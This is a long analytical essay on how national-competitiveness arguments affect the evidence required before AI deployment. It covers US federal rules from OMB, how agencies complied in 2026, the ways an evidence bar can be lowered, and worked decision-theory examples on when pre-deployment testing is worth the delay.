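# How arguments about national competitiveness affect the evidence required before AI is deployed

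## What evidence is demanded before AI is used, and how the demand can fall

Governments, hospitals, armies and schools increasingly rely on artificial intelligence (AI), and most want some proof that a system works before they depend on it. The evidence bar is the kind and amount of proof that someone must produce before anyone may use, buy or sell an AI system. Some officials and companies use the race argument to call for a lower bar. They argue that AI is a contest between nations, that rival countries will not wait, and that delay is a loss, so a country should require less evidence before it deploys AI. Whether this argument is sound and whether it has lowered any bar are separate questions, and answering either requires a way to tell when a bar has moved.

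How demanding an evidence requirement is depends on what kind of evidence counts, how much is enough, who produces it, whether it comes before or after use, and what happens if it is missing.

A benefits office that wants software to flag suspicious claims, for example, could accept the vendor's accuracy figures, run the tool on past claims, or have caseworkers try it on live ones. It also has to decide how much testing is enough. If the software makes no errors on 300 past claims, its true error rate could still be about one in a hundred (the usual rule of thumb for a 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of error-free trials). To rule out an error rate of one in a thousand, the office would need about 3,000 claims without an error. It must also decide who runs the test, since a vendor with a sale at stake may choose easier cases than an auditor would. Finally, the office needs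 a rule for evidence that never arrives. This rule assigns the burden of proof by deciding whether the party that wants to deploy or the party that objects must act when nobody knows how well the software works.

Pre-deployment evidence means tests, trials or reviews completed before real use, while post-deployment monitoring means watching for failures once the system is running. Fraud patterns change, so a tool that did well on last year's claims can go wrong on this year's, and only monitoring will show this. But monitoring reveals the error only after a claimant has lost a payment, and only if someone is looking. Relying on monitoring also tends to shift the burden of proof, because a missing result keeps the tool switched off while the office is still testing it but usually leaves it on once it is live.

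How easily an evidence requirement can be lowered also depends on who sets it. A legislature that writes one into law must normally pass another law to change it. A regulator fills in what the law leaves open and can often revise its guidance on its own. A buyer can put a requirement into its contracts. The General Services Administration, which purchases for much of the US government, set AI-specific contract language to take effect on October 19, 2026, with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). Developers can also set requirements for themselves in policies that they can usually rewrite. Makers of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time) do this when they promise certain tests before release.

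### A US rule for federal agencies

The US government's rule for its own use of AI combines these layers. Congress required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to issue guidance, and left most of the detail to OMB. The current version is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), whose main requirements concern "high-impact" AI.

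Before deploying such a system, an agency must write an impact assessment and test the system in a way that reflects the outcomes the agency expects in real use. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model may test it by sending queries and observing the answers.

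OMB doesn't set a required accuracy or number of trials. Agencies match their effort to the risk they anticipate, so the amount of evidence depends heavily on whether a use counts as high-impact. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use meet this test, including medical diagnosis, biometric identification by police, and hiring. An official can still decide that a particular tool is not high-impact by documenting the reason to the agency's chief AI officer.

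The agency produces the evidence about itself. A reviewer who took no part in development examines the assessment but works for the same agency, and OMB encourages agencies to let the official accountable for the tool's mission sign off on the risk. The agency tests and assesses the tool before using it, then continues with monitoring, staff training, human oversight and appeals. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

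If the evidence is missing, the agency must stop using the tool unless it has a waiver. A waiver requires the chief AI officer to find in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". On paper, the agency that wants to deploy the tool bears the burden of proof. The rule does not cover AI inside national security systems. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo of June 2026 pressed national security agencies to move faster.

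### What changed from the 2024 rule

M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The change came with language about national rivalry. A January 2025 executive order had directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance", according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

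Despite that order, the new rule is close to the 2024 text. It keeps the "principal basis" test, the pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and the duty to shut down non-compliant tools, and its grounds for a waiver are word for word the same.

OMB removed several specific requirements in 2025. Under its 2024 text, agencies should not use a tool unless tests, in conditions as close as possible to real ones, showed that it would deliver its benefits and that its risks were under control. The benefits also had to meaningfully outweigh the risks. The 2025 text still requires agencies to stop using a tool if they cannot properly mitigate its risk, but it no longer requires them to weigh benefits against risks. For tools that affect people's rights, OMB also dropped the duties to measure whether performance differs between demographic groups and to notify people of adverse decisions that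 result from AI, along with the option of choosing a human instead. Impact assessments must still address unlawful discrimination, but describing a possible disparity is much weaker evidence than measuring one.

The 2025 replacement also loosened the procedure. Under the 2024 rule, only the chief AI officer could decide that a tool presumed to be risky fell outside its scope, and only after a documented risk assessment of that system. The officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Since 2025, an "appropriate agency official" can make the decision. The exemption for pilots is also new; OMB had earlier treated them as a last stage of testing. The replacement gave agencies that should have complied by December 1, 2024 until April 3, 2026.

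### What agencies did in 2026

When that date came, FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies how they had complied. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that their answers varied widely. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and had retired or pulled back four others. NASA said its one high-impact tool had proper guardrails, though its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Department of Energy relabeled its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

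Even the good results need caution, because agencies report on themselves, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail. A completed field shows that an agency claims to have tested a tool, but not how well the tool performed.

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in late July. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had supplied earlier, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license-plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025. But the department also raised an airport screening tool to high-impact, and ICE retired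 a score, first deployed in 2019, that estimated which immigrants might abscond. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, judge that the department and ICE failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

Homeland Security was already downgrading AI uses before the rule changed in 2025. Under the earlier rule, M-24-10, it first classed 33% of its AI uses as affecting safety or rights, then downgraded several immigration tools and ended at 20%, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. In a later inventory of 238 uses, the department kept 55 as high-impact and decided that 49 others it had presumed high-impact were not, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts*.

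Hiring is the clearest example of how much depends on that definition. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI which helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, even though hiring is one of the 15 categories presumed to be. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review supplies the justification for the decision. In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (FedScoop, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the guidance generally a positive step. But he objected that a tool that assesses and recommends candidates will plausibly shape who gets the job, and that it would escape the required safeguards. His objection seems right wherever reviewers are busy and read little beyond the AI's summary.

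OPM argued from efficiency. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri hire a federal employee*, and OPM said agencies were being "overly cautious". The argument is that delay forfeits the benefits of a system that would have worked, which is true whether or not another country is competing.

### Eight ways a bar can fall

Repeal is only the most visible way for a bar to come down. The others often leave the rule standing:

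- A government repeals the rule. OMB's 2025 memorandum ended the specific duty to measure demographic disparities in rights-affecting tools.
- The product moves outside the rule's scope. Energy's relabeled Copilot assistants did, and the US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 software guidance did something similar for some clinical tools.
- An official waives the rule. Energy's chief AI officer waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.
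- The start date slips. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI.
- Proof moves from before use to after it. In January 2026 ICE was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, while still working on its impact assessment, FedScoop reported.
- The reviewers lose staff. An Agriculture Department official called it "untenable", after cuts, to keep a human in the loop, as Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026).
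- A deadline leaves no time to test. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release.
- Usage replaces performance as the measure. Agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, about double the year before by the count in Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and that total would be the same if none of them worked.

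Repeals and postponements leave a public record. Cutting review staff or setting a short deadline can reduce the evidence demanded without changing the rule's text, so anyone who compares only the texts will miss it. Federal agencies appear to avoid evidence requirements most often by declaring a tool low-impact, which puts it outside the requirements' scope. Waivers are rare, probably because an agency that can make such a declaration has little need of one, and few people check these declarations. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in its inventory. Its inspector general has since called for better classification of them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

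Lowering the requirements can still be an improvement. An appeals process for an assistant that drafts routine emails protects nobody, and the Department of Energy may well have been right about Copilot. The Federation of American Scientists found that adding AI guidance to ordinary procurement rules can leave agencies and vendors unsure when in a purchase to assess risk. That confusion wastes time without helping anyone learn about the system.

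Abandoning a requirement is a real loss when the evidence it would have produced could have changed the decision. If a test showed the benefits office that its software wrongly flags one group of claimants twice as often as another, the office would have good reason to fix the software or stop using it. Removing a second form that records the same test for a different office would leave no claimant worse off.

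## What the competitiveness framing claims

OPM defended its lenient reading of the hiring rule by pointing to slow federal hiring, a problem the government would have even if no other country used AI. The White House often starts with foreign competition instead. The introduction to its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a set of policy recommendations from President Donald Trump's advisers, begins with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

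The competitiveness framing presents a decision about AI as a move in a contest between countries, so that delay counts as a national loss. This framing alone doesn't settle how much testing a country should require. The race argument adds the claim that a country should accept less evidence before deployment in order to compete. Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), calls this trade the "Regulation Sacrifice". Some firm believers in the contest reject the trade.

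### How the framing reached federal policy

American worries about losing to China took shape in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Lin (2026) writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI now mentions that goal. Companies soon drew on these worries. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones.

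Under President Joe Biden, the same worry accompanied more oversight. His administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and a year later Biden signed an executive order that included basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies. In his farewell address, he insisted that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and warned that without safeguards AI could create new threats.

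Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled leading American ones, the same day, and Senator Chuck Schumer soon told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

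Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which required OMB to revise its 2024 memorandum. In the order, Trump justified pursuing AI dominance as a way to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any actions that stood in the way of that goal. Until they could make those changes, they were to grant every available exemption. The order does not mention a rival country or a specific test. Trump let officials decide which requirements were obstacles, and OMB kept most of its own in its 2025 memorandum.

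The Action Plan followed in July 2025 and drew a comparison to the space race. Trump signed an order to promote AI exports that same month. In December he signed another, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which again tied American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". Despite the rivalry, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were due to continue a dialogue on AI at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026).

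### Four contests

The White House predicts in the plan that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". That prediction combines several contests, and a delay would harm the country much more in some than in others. If a regulator wants six more months of trials for software that looks for tumors in chest scans, for example, the country's loss depends on which contest is meant.

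A country that delays scan software for testing loses almost nothing in a race to build the strongest model, since such software doesn't help anyone train a frontier model. The most dramatic version of the race argument gained followers in Washington after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive soon and suddenly, and to give the first country to have it a lasting advantage. If they are right, a few months could matter enormously. But testing a model before release delays the release, and the developer can usually keep training its next model in the meantime. Testing slows the race only if it ties up researchers or computing power, or holds back revenue that the developer needs.

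The lead may not last, either. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had mastered the approach four months later. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, use this case to argue that AI knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up also speeds up its competitors. They concede that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking for decades, but those leads rest on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. AI that improves itself could still turn a short lead into a long one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to prevent that, but nobody has yet observed the full process, so their forecast remains untested.

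An adoption race is a contest over who puts AI to use fastest. The scan trials do slow a country down in this race, as does any other delay in a hospital, office or factory, because the loss grows with each month that a useful tool sits idle. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* defends this version, arguing that the largest benefits will go to countries that get from invention to widespread use, and compares the task to a marathon. But buying a tool early doesn't guarantee a benefit. If the scan software misses tumors, the hospitals that waited are better off than those that didn't, and the failure may make doctors wary of the next product. The article itself blames public anxiety for slowing American adoption. Someone who takes the adoption race seriously therefore has a reason to want good evidence, at least where failures would be visible and frightening.

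China's government appears to care more about adoption than about AGI. According to Transformer, its AI+ Initiative, a national strategy for spreading AI through industry, doesn't mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" toward it. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. But in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan describes Chinese developers as competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Chan told a congressional committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered. An official who cites China's progress with factory robots as a reason to release an American frontier model sooner is confusing the race to adopt AI with the race to build AGI.

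Economic competitiveness is about sales, market share and whose standards other countries use. Trump's export order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), aims to have American AI technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide. For David Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". During the six months of trials, the scan company may lose foreign sales to a Chinese competitor, but the loss is lasting only if customers find it hard to switch later. Arbel and Tokson see few signs that AI products lock customers in, though a hospital that has trained its staff on one system may find it hard to change. The trials may also not reduce foreign sales at all, since an American regulator decides what American hospitals may use, and the results may help persuade a hospital in Brazil to buy.

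A military threat can make delay far more harmful, because a country that loses a war may not get a second chance. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, told a House subcommittee that the country that can "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting wins". "Effectively" matters as much as "rapidly", because a targeting system that fails in combat can do more damage than one that arrives late. Delay causes this military harm only for systems that affect the military balance, so spending six more months testing an AI that reads chest scans would not cause it.

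It is a mistake to use the stakes of one contest to justify rushing a product that belongs to another. The prospect of losing a war is a reason to hurry some things, but a speaker who calls every contest "the AI race" can also use it to rush a hospital's purchase of an AI system.

### Would the reason survive without a rival?

Many arguments against testing AI have nothing to do with other countries, even when people make them in speeches about national competitiveness. An argument that would still hold if no other country had AI is not about competitiveness.

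The argument that patients are waiting passes the test because it doesn't depend on another country. So does the complaint that a rule is badly made, for instance because it requires the same test result on two forms. The claim that regulation discourages investment passes if strict testing leads investors to put their money into something other than AI, but fails if it leads them to fund AI abroad, because the claim then depends on there being another country where AI companies can operate. A delay often does both kinds of harm, and the test identifies the harm that exists only because another country may gain ground in the meantime.

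Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 shows why the test is useful. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* reports his warning that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it’s taking off". He also said that onerous rules would unfairly benefit incumbents, a line the White House quotes in its plan. Both reasons would hold even if only America had AI. Elsewhere, Vance has argued that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", a reason that depends entirely on competition from the People's Republic of China.

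Although the Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race", its argument about health care does not depend on competition with other countries. The plan says that slow adoption, rather than a shortage of models or tools, holds AI back, and that critical sectors such as health care are especially slow. It attributes this to distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governance and reducing risk, which leaves hospitals with too little guidance. It proposes a "try-first" culture as the remedy.

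Likewise, only some of the recommendations that follow depend on there being a rival. The White House proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can deploy and test AI tools quickly if they agree to share data and results. It also wants national standards for AI in fields such as health care, and measurements of how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. This work could give hospitals more evidence than they have now, although sandboxes would produce some of it after real use had begun. Two other proposals do depend on a rival. They are to compare how far American and foreign security agencies have adopted AI, and to gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

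The test shows what a speaker needs to prove. Someone who says that patients are waiting needs to estimate how many the software would help. Someone who says that China will get ahead has more to prove, because they need to explain what China would gain during the delay, how that would hurt the United States, and whether the United States could catch up afterward. The test doesn't determine whether a reason is good. Other countries do have AI, so a reason that fails the test can still be a good one. The test also doesn't reveal motives, since an official may have wanted to loosen a rule for years and won enough votes only after China came up.

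### Do countries compete as companies do?

In *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (1994), written when Americans were worried about Japan, the economist Paul Krugman argued that most claims of this second kind fail when the rivalry is economic. A company that cannot pay its workers and suppliers goes out of business, but a country has no equivalent point of failure. Coca-Cola and Pepsi sell almost nothing to each other, so one's gain is largely the other's loss, whereas countries are each other's customers and suppliers. Growth abroad can make a country richer by giving it bigger markets and cheaper imports. Krugman argued that living standards depend mostly on how productive a country is at home, and hardly at all on how productive it is compared with others.

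If Krugman is right, Americans lose little when Chinese hospitals get good scan software first, and they may later be able to buy it cheaply. They do lose if their own hospitals go without software that works, but that loss doesn't depend on what China has. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) similarly argues that the arms-race metaphor presents a broad source of growth as a zero-sum contest. Some critics of the metaphor still make the assumption that Krugman attacked. James Lewis, of the think tank CEPA, calls talk of an AI arms race intellectually lazy and describes AI as largely a business competition, but he measures nations by income and market share, as he would companies.

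A branch of trade theory that Krugman helped develop allows an exception to his objection. In an industry so expensive to enter that only a few firms survive, those firms can earn unusually high profits, and a country may gain by hosting them. Frontier AI could be such an industry. But the gain would be financial, and a government could weigh it against the harm that untested products might do. Krugman also granted that countries compete for status and power, so his objection seriously weakens the economic version of the framing but has little bearing on the military one.

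### From rival to threat

The military version draws on a different kind of authority. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how leaders take an issue out of ordinary politics. A leader declares that something threatens the survival of something the audience values, such as the state. If the audience accepts this, the leader can justify measures that would normally be out of bounds, such as secrecy or skipping the usual procedures. Buzan and colleagues called this process securitization, and called the declaration alone, before the audience accepts it, a "securitizing move". Their theory concerns what people allow once they believe in a threat, whether or not it is real.

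Talk of an AI race often presents AI as a matter of national security. Trump calls technological dominance "a national security imperative" on the plan's opening page, and Marco Rubio, one of its signatories, called winning "non-negotiable" in a statement reproduced by the law firm Katten. A study of the phrase "AI cold war" by He and Heeks concludes that securitization largely shaped that narrative. Congress seems to have been receptive. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses frequently treated hostile competition between countries as inevitable, and that several senators then adopted the witnesses' link between unfettered AI development and American values.

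Exceptional measures have been slower to follow, at least for civilian agencies. Executive Order 14179 told agencies to act "consistent with applicable law", and OMB rewrote its memorandum through its usual process. Treating AI as a security matter can also lead officials to require more evidence, because those who fear a technology want to know what it can do. The White House plan that promises to cut red tape also calls for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

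### Who has used the argument, and for what

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shuxian Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, traces how technology companies have used the China argument to seek military contracts, government support, looser regulation and changes to export controls. Liu covered much of this in the Transformer article. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing, also used the argument.

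Companies have also drawn opposite conclusions from the competitiveness argument. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports so that China would stay behind, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, called such controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Since the argument can support either position, it cannot settle which is right. It cannot settle whether to cut testing either, because that is only one of many things a government could do to win a race, and someone still has to show that it would help.

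The study documents who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but it cannot show how often the argument changed an official's mind. A company with an interest in a claim may still be right, and Liu grants that some advocates are sincere. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also paid for some of the think-tank work and congressional fellowships that the article describes.

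Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, in a judgment quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and says that the idea of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That seems plausible for superintelligence, since Chinese planners write little even about AGI, but it would be wrong about the rivalry in general. Lewis, who dislikes the race metaphor, still thinks that China wants to surpass the United States. A panelist at a June 2026 Brookings discussion called the race partly an after-the-fact rationalization of American policy, but accepted that some people on both sides fully believe in it. The belief may also become self-fulfilling, since China could feel compelled to race if it concludes that America already is.

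### What sincere supporters believe

Supporters can accept that companies profit from the argument and still think it correct. They argue that powerful AI would do scientific, industrial and military work at once, so the country that led in AI might not have to win the lead in each field separately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds such systems first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay "Situational Awareness" (2024) that "the free world’s very survival is at stake". On this view, approving bad software is a much smaller mistake than letting a rival take the lead, because a democracy can usually withdraw the software but could not undo a rival's permanent military superiority. Supporters also argue that holding back would not prevent the dangers of AI, because the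 rival would keep building it, perhaps with less outside scrutiny.

The competitiveness argument is serious wherever testing would cause a permanent loss. Amodei proposed that allied democracies build up quickly while denying rivals key chips, and Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. Neither made weaker testing central to his proposal. If export controls hold China back, they also give American developers time to test.

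Other supporters reject that route. In *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, the consulting firm American Global Strategies argues that heavy-handed attempts to slow China are likely to backfire, and that the contest will depend largely on which country innovates and spreads its technology fastest. A government that agrees has to get its whole lead by moving faster, and the months it spends on testing are an obvious place to look for time to cut.

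## How much evidence is enough when waiting has a cost

To decide whether to cut six months of trials to move faster, a government has to judge how much evidence it needs. That depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do and on what people lose while they wait. Drug trials and laboratory studies have standard thresholds, but these are conventions, and no fixed amount of evidence is enough for every decision.

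### Why the cost of a mistake matters

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should be very sure before they accept that a drug is free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but they can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

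Another philosopher, Carl Hempel, used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the idea to animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. If a study finds a cancer risk that isn't there, regulators impose needless costs on industry, and if it misses a real one, the public gets too little protection. For a given experiment, a stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but more missed risks. A larger experiment reduces both errors but costs more, and a two-year cancer study with 200 rats already cost roughly $3 million.

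The same trade-off comes up in scoring the results. Pathologists examined the same rat liver slides, from a 1978 Dow Chemical study, on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumors. The paper industry requested the 1990 count, in which seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rule as a result. A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless accepts a greater risk to public health, intentionally or not. People who test AI face similar choices. If chest-scan software doesn't flag a faint shadow that two radiologists disagree about, someone has to decide whether that was an error, and a lenient scorer can weaken the evidence required without changing the pass mark.

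Some philosophers would keep such considerations out of science. They say researchers should report how strong the evidence is and leave the consequences to whoever acts on it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, defend a view of this kind. They separate accepting a claim from deciding to act on it, and warn that if social values can set the standard of evidence, people can adjust the standard until they get the answer they want. Douglas had answered earlier versions of this objection by arguing that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, and that scientists take many of these risks at stages of their work that officials never see.

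This dispute matters less for deployment, because deploying a system is plainly an action. But the warning about wishful thinking applies to the race argument. Competition with China may be a reason to accept a greater chance of harm from the scan software, but it is not evidence that the software is safe. An official can fairly cite the competition to argue for requiring less evidence, but should not change the estimate of the risk because of it.

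### Deploying a system or staying out

The simplest version of the problem has two options, which are to deploy a system or never to deploy it. Let p be the probability that the system is safe, meaning here that it would do more good than harm. If it is safe, deploying it brings a benefit B. If it is harmful, deploying it causes a loss L. Staying out brings neither. Deployment is then worth p × B − (1 − p) × L on average, which is above zero when

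p > L / (L + B)

When the loss would be as large as the benefit, a decision-maker needs to be just over 50% confident that a system is safe. When the loss would be nine times as large, the required confidence is 90%. With a loss of 60 and a benefit of 36, it is 60/(60 + 36), or 62.5%. The formula gives the required confidence, but the amount of evidence needed to reach it depends on how confident the decision-maker already is. Someone who has good reason to think the system is safe needs less new evidence than someone who knows nothing about it.

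Rivalry makes staying out worse. Suppose that staying out when the system would have been safe also lets a rival gain ground worth 36. The benefit of deploying a safe system is then effectively 72, and the required confidence falls to 60/132, or about 0.45. The race argument is valid in this simple form, since a government that is 50% confident should deploy if it has a rival and stay out if it doesn't.

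That figure assumes that a harmful system would do nothing to hold back the rival, but a flawed weapon might still deter an enemy. If a harmful system would hold back the rival as much as a safe one, the required confidence drops further, to 0.25.

### When a test is worth the wait

In practice, a regulator can usually test the system before deployment, rather than having to choose between deploying now and never deploying. Anyone making the race argument therefore has to justify skipping or shortening the test.

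We can return to the scan software with invented numbers. The regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the software is harmful, perhaps because doctors would rely on it and stop noticing the tumors it misses. If it is good, it brings 1 unit of benefit a month for 36 months, until a better product replaces it. If it is harmful, it causes a loss of 60 units. Deploying it now has an expected value of 0.7 × 36 − 0.3 × 60, or 7.2 units.

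A six-month test would catch 90% of harmful systems and pass 95% of good ones. A good system that passes has only 30 useful months left, so the expected value of testing first is 0.7 × 0.95 × 30 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 60 = 18.15, which is 10.95 more than deploying now. Testing reduces expected harm by 16.2, but it also reduces expected benefit by 4.2 through the delay and by 1.05 through rejecting some good systems.

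A pass raises the regulator's confidence that the software is safe from 70% to about 96%, and a failure lowers it to about 11%. The regulator could then run a second six-month test, just as accurate, whose mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the possible loss:

| Choice | Value if the loss is 60 | Value if the loss is 600 |
|---|---|---|
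| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy now | 7.2 | −154.8 |
| Test for six months and deploy after a pass | 18.15 | 1.95 |
| Test twice over a year and deploy after two passes | 14.98 | 13.36 |

With a loss of 60, one test is enough, because the remaining risk is too small to justify another six months without the software. With a loss of 600, the regulator needs to be about 95% confident after the first test, and a pass barely makes it that confident, so the second test is well worth the delay.

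A rival may also gain ground during each month of testing. With a loss of 60, skipping the test is then worthwhile only if the ground lost to the rival is worth more than 10.95 over six months, or about 1.8 a month, which is nearly twice the software's monthly benefit. With a loss of 600, the figure is about 26 a month. So someone who wants to skip the test has to show that the value of the lost ground is large compared with what the product is worth, and very large if the product could do serious harm.

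A much smaller rivalry cost can justify a shorter test. Suppose a three-month version would catch 75% of harmful systems and still pass 95% of good ones. It would be worth about 17.4, slightly less than the six-month test, and would become the better choice once the rivalry cost exceeded about 0.24 a month. The shorter test also weakens the case for not testing at all, which would be better only if the rivalry cost exceeded about 3.4 a month. Anyone seriously worried about falling behind therefore has good reason to fund faster tests.

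These results rest on simplifying assumptions: the software is either wholly good or wholly harmful, the test itself is free, a benefit three years away counts as much as one today, and the whole loss occurs once the software is in use. If monitoring could instead catch the problem in time to halve the loss, a rivalry cost of about 0.5 a month would be enough to justify skipping the test.

The figure of 1.8 also assumes that the rival gains only during the test, whatever the result. But a failed test would keep the software out of use for the full three years. If only good software holds back the rival, counting that longer absence raises the figure slightly, to about 2.1. If harmful software would also hold back the rival, the figure falls to about 0.7, which is less than the software's own monthly benefit. The race argument is therefore much stronger for products that would help against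 a rival even if they were harmful, though the rivalry cost in any given case may not be real.

The estimate that 30% of such systems are harmful matters just as much. If the chance were below about 12%, the six-month test would not be worth the delay even without a rival. A developer who believes the chance is 5% will see the test as a waste of time, while a regulator who believes it is 30% will think the test well worth the delay. They may appear to be arguing about China when they disagree about how likely the system is to be harmful.

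Developers also have less to lose. A company that would pay for only a tenth of the harm faces a loss of 6 instead of 60. Even if it received the software's entire benefit, it would do better to skip the test, whether or not it had a foreign or domestic rival.

A product with a short useful life offers less benefit, which weakens the common complaint that AI improves too quickly for testing to keep up. If the scan software would be useful for only 12 months, deploying it now would be worth −9.6, while spending six of those months on testing would still be worth 2.19.

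### What drug trials suggest

Economists have tried to estimate how much evidence to require using real data, mostly in medicine. The threshold for success in a standard drug trial gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expects trials to meet this standard whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what the threshold would be if it depended on the harm from approving an ineffective drug and the harm from rejecting an effective one.

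Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects without benefit, while rejecting an effective one leaves them with their disease. In a 2015 working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo used national data on deaths and disability to measure both harms on one scale. The harm per patient was 0.07 for side effects, 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They assumed a new drug has an even chance of working. They also counted the harm to volunteers who take an ineffective drug during the trial, and the delay each additional volunteer causes for patients waiting for an effective one. They then looked for the trial size and approval threshold that would do the least harm overall.

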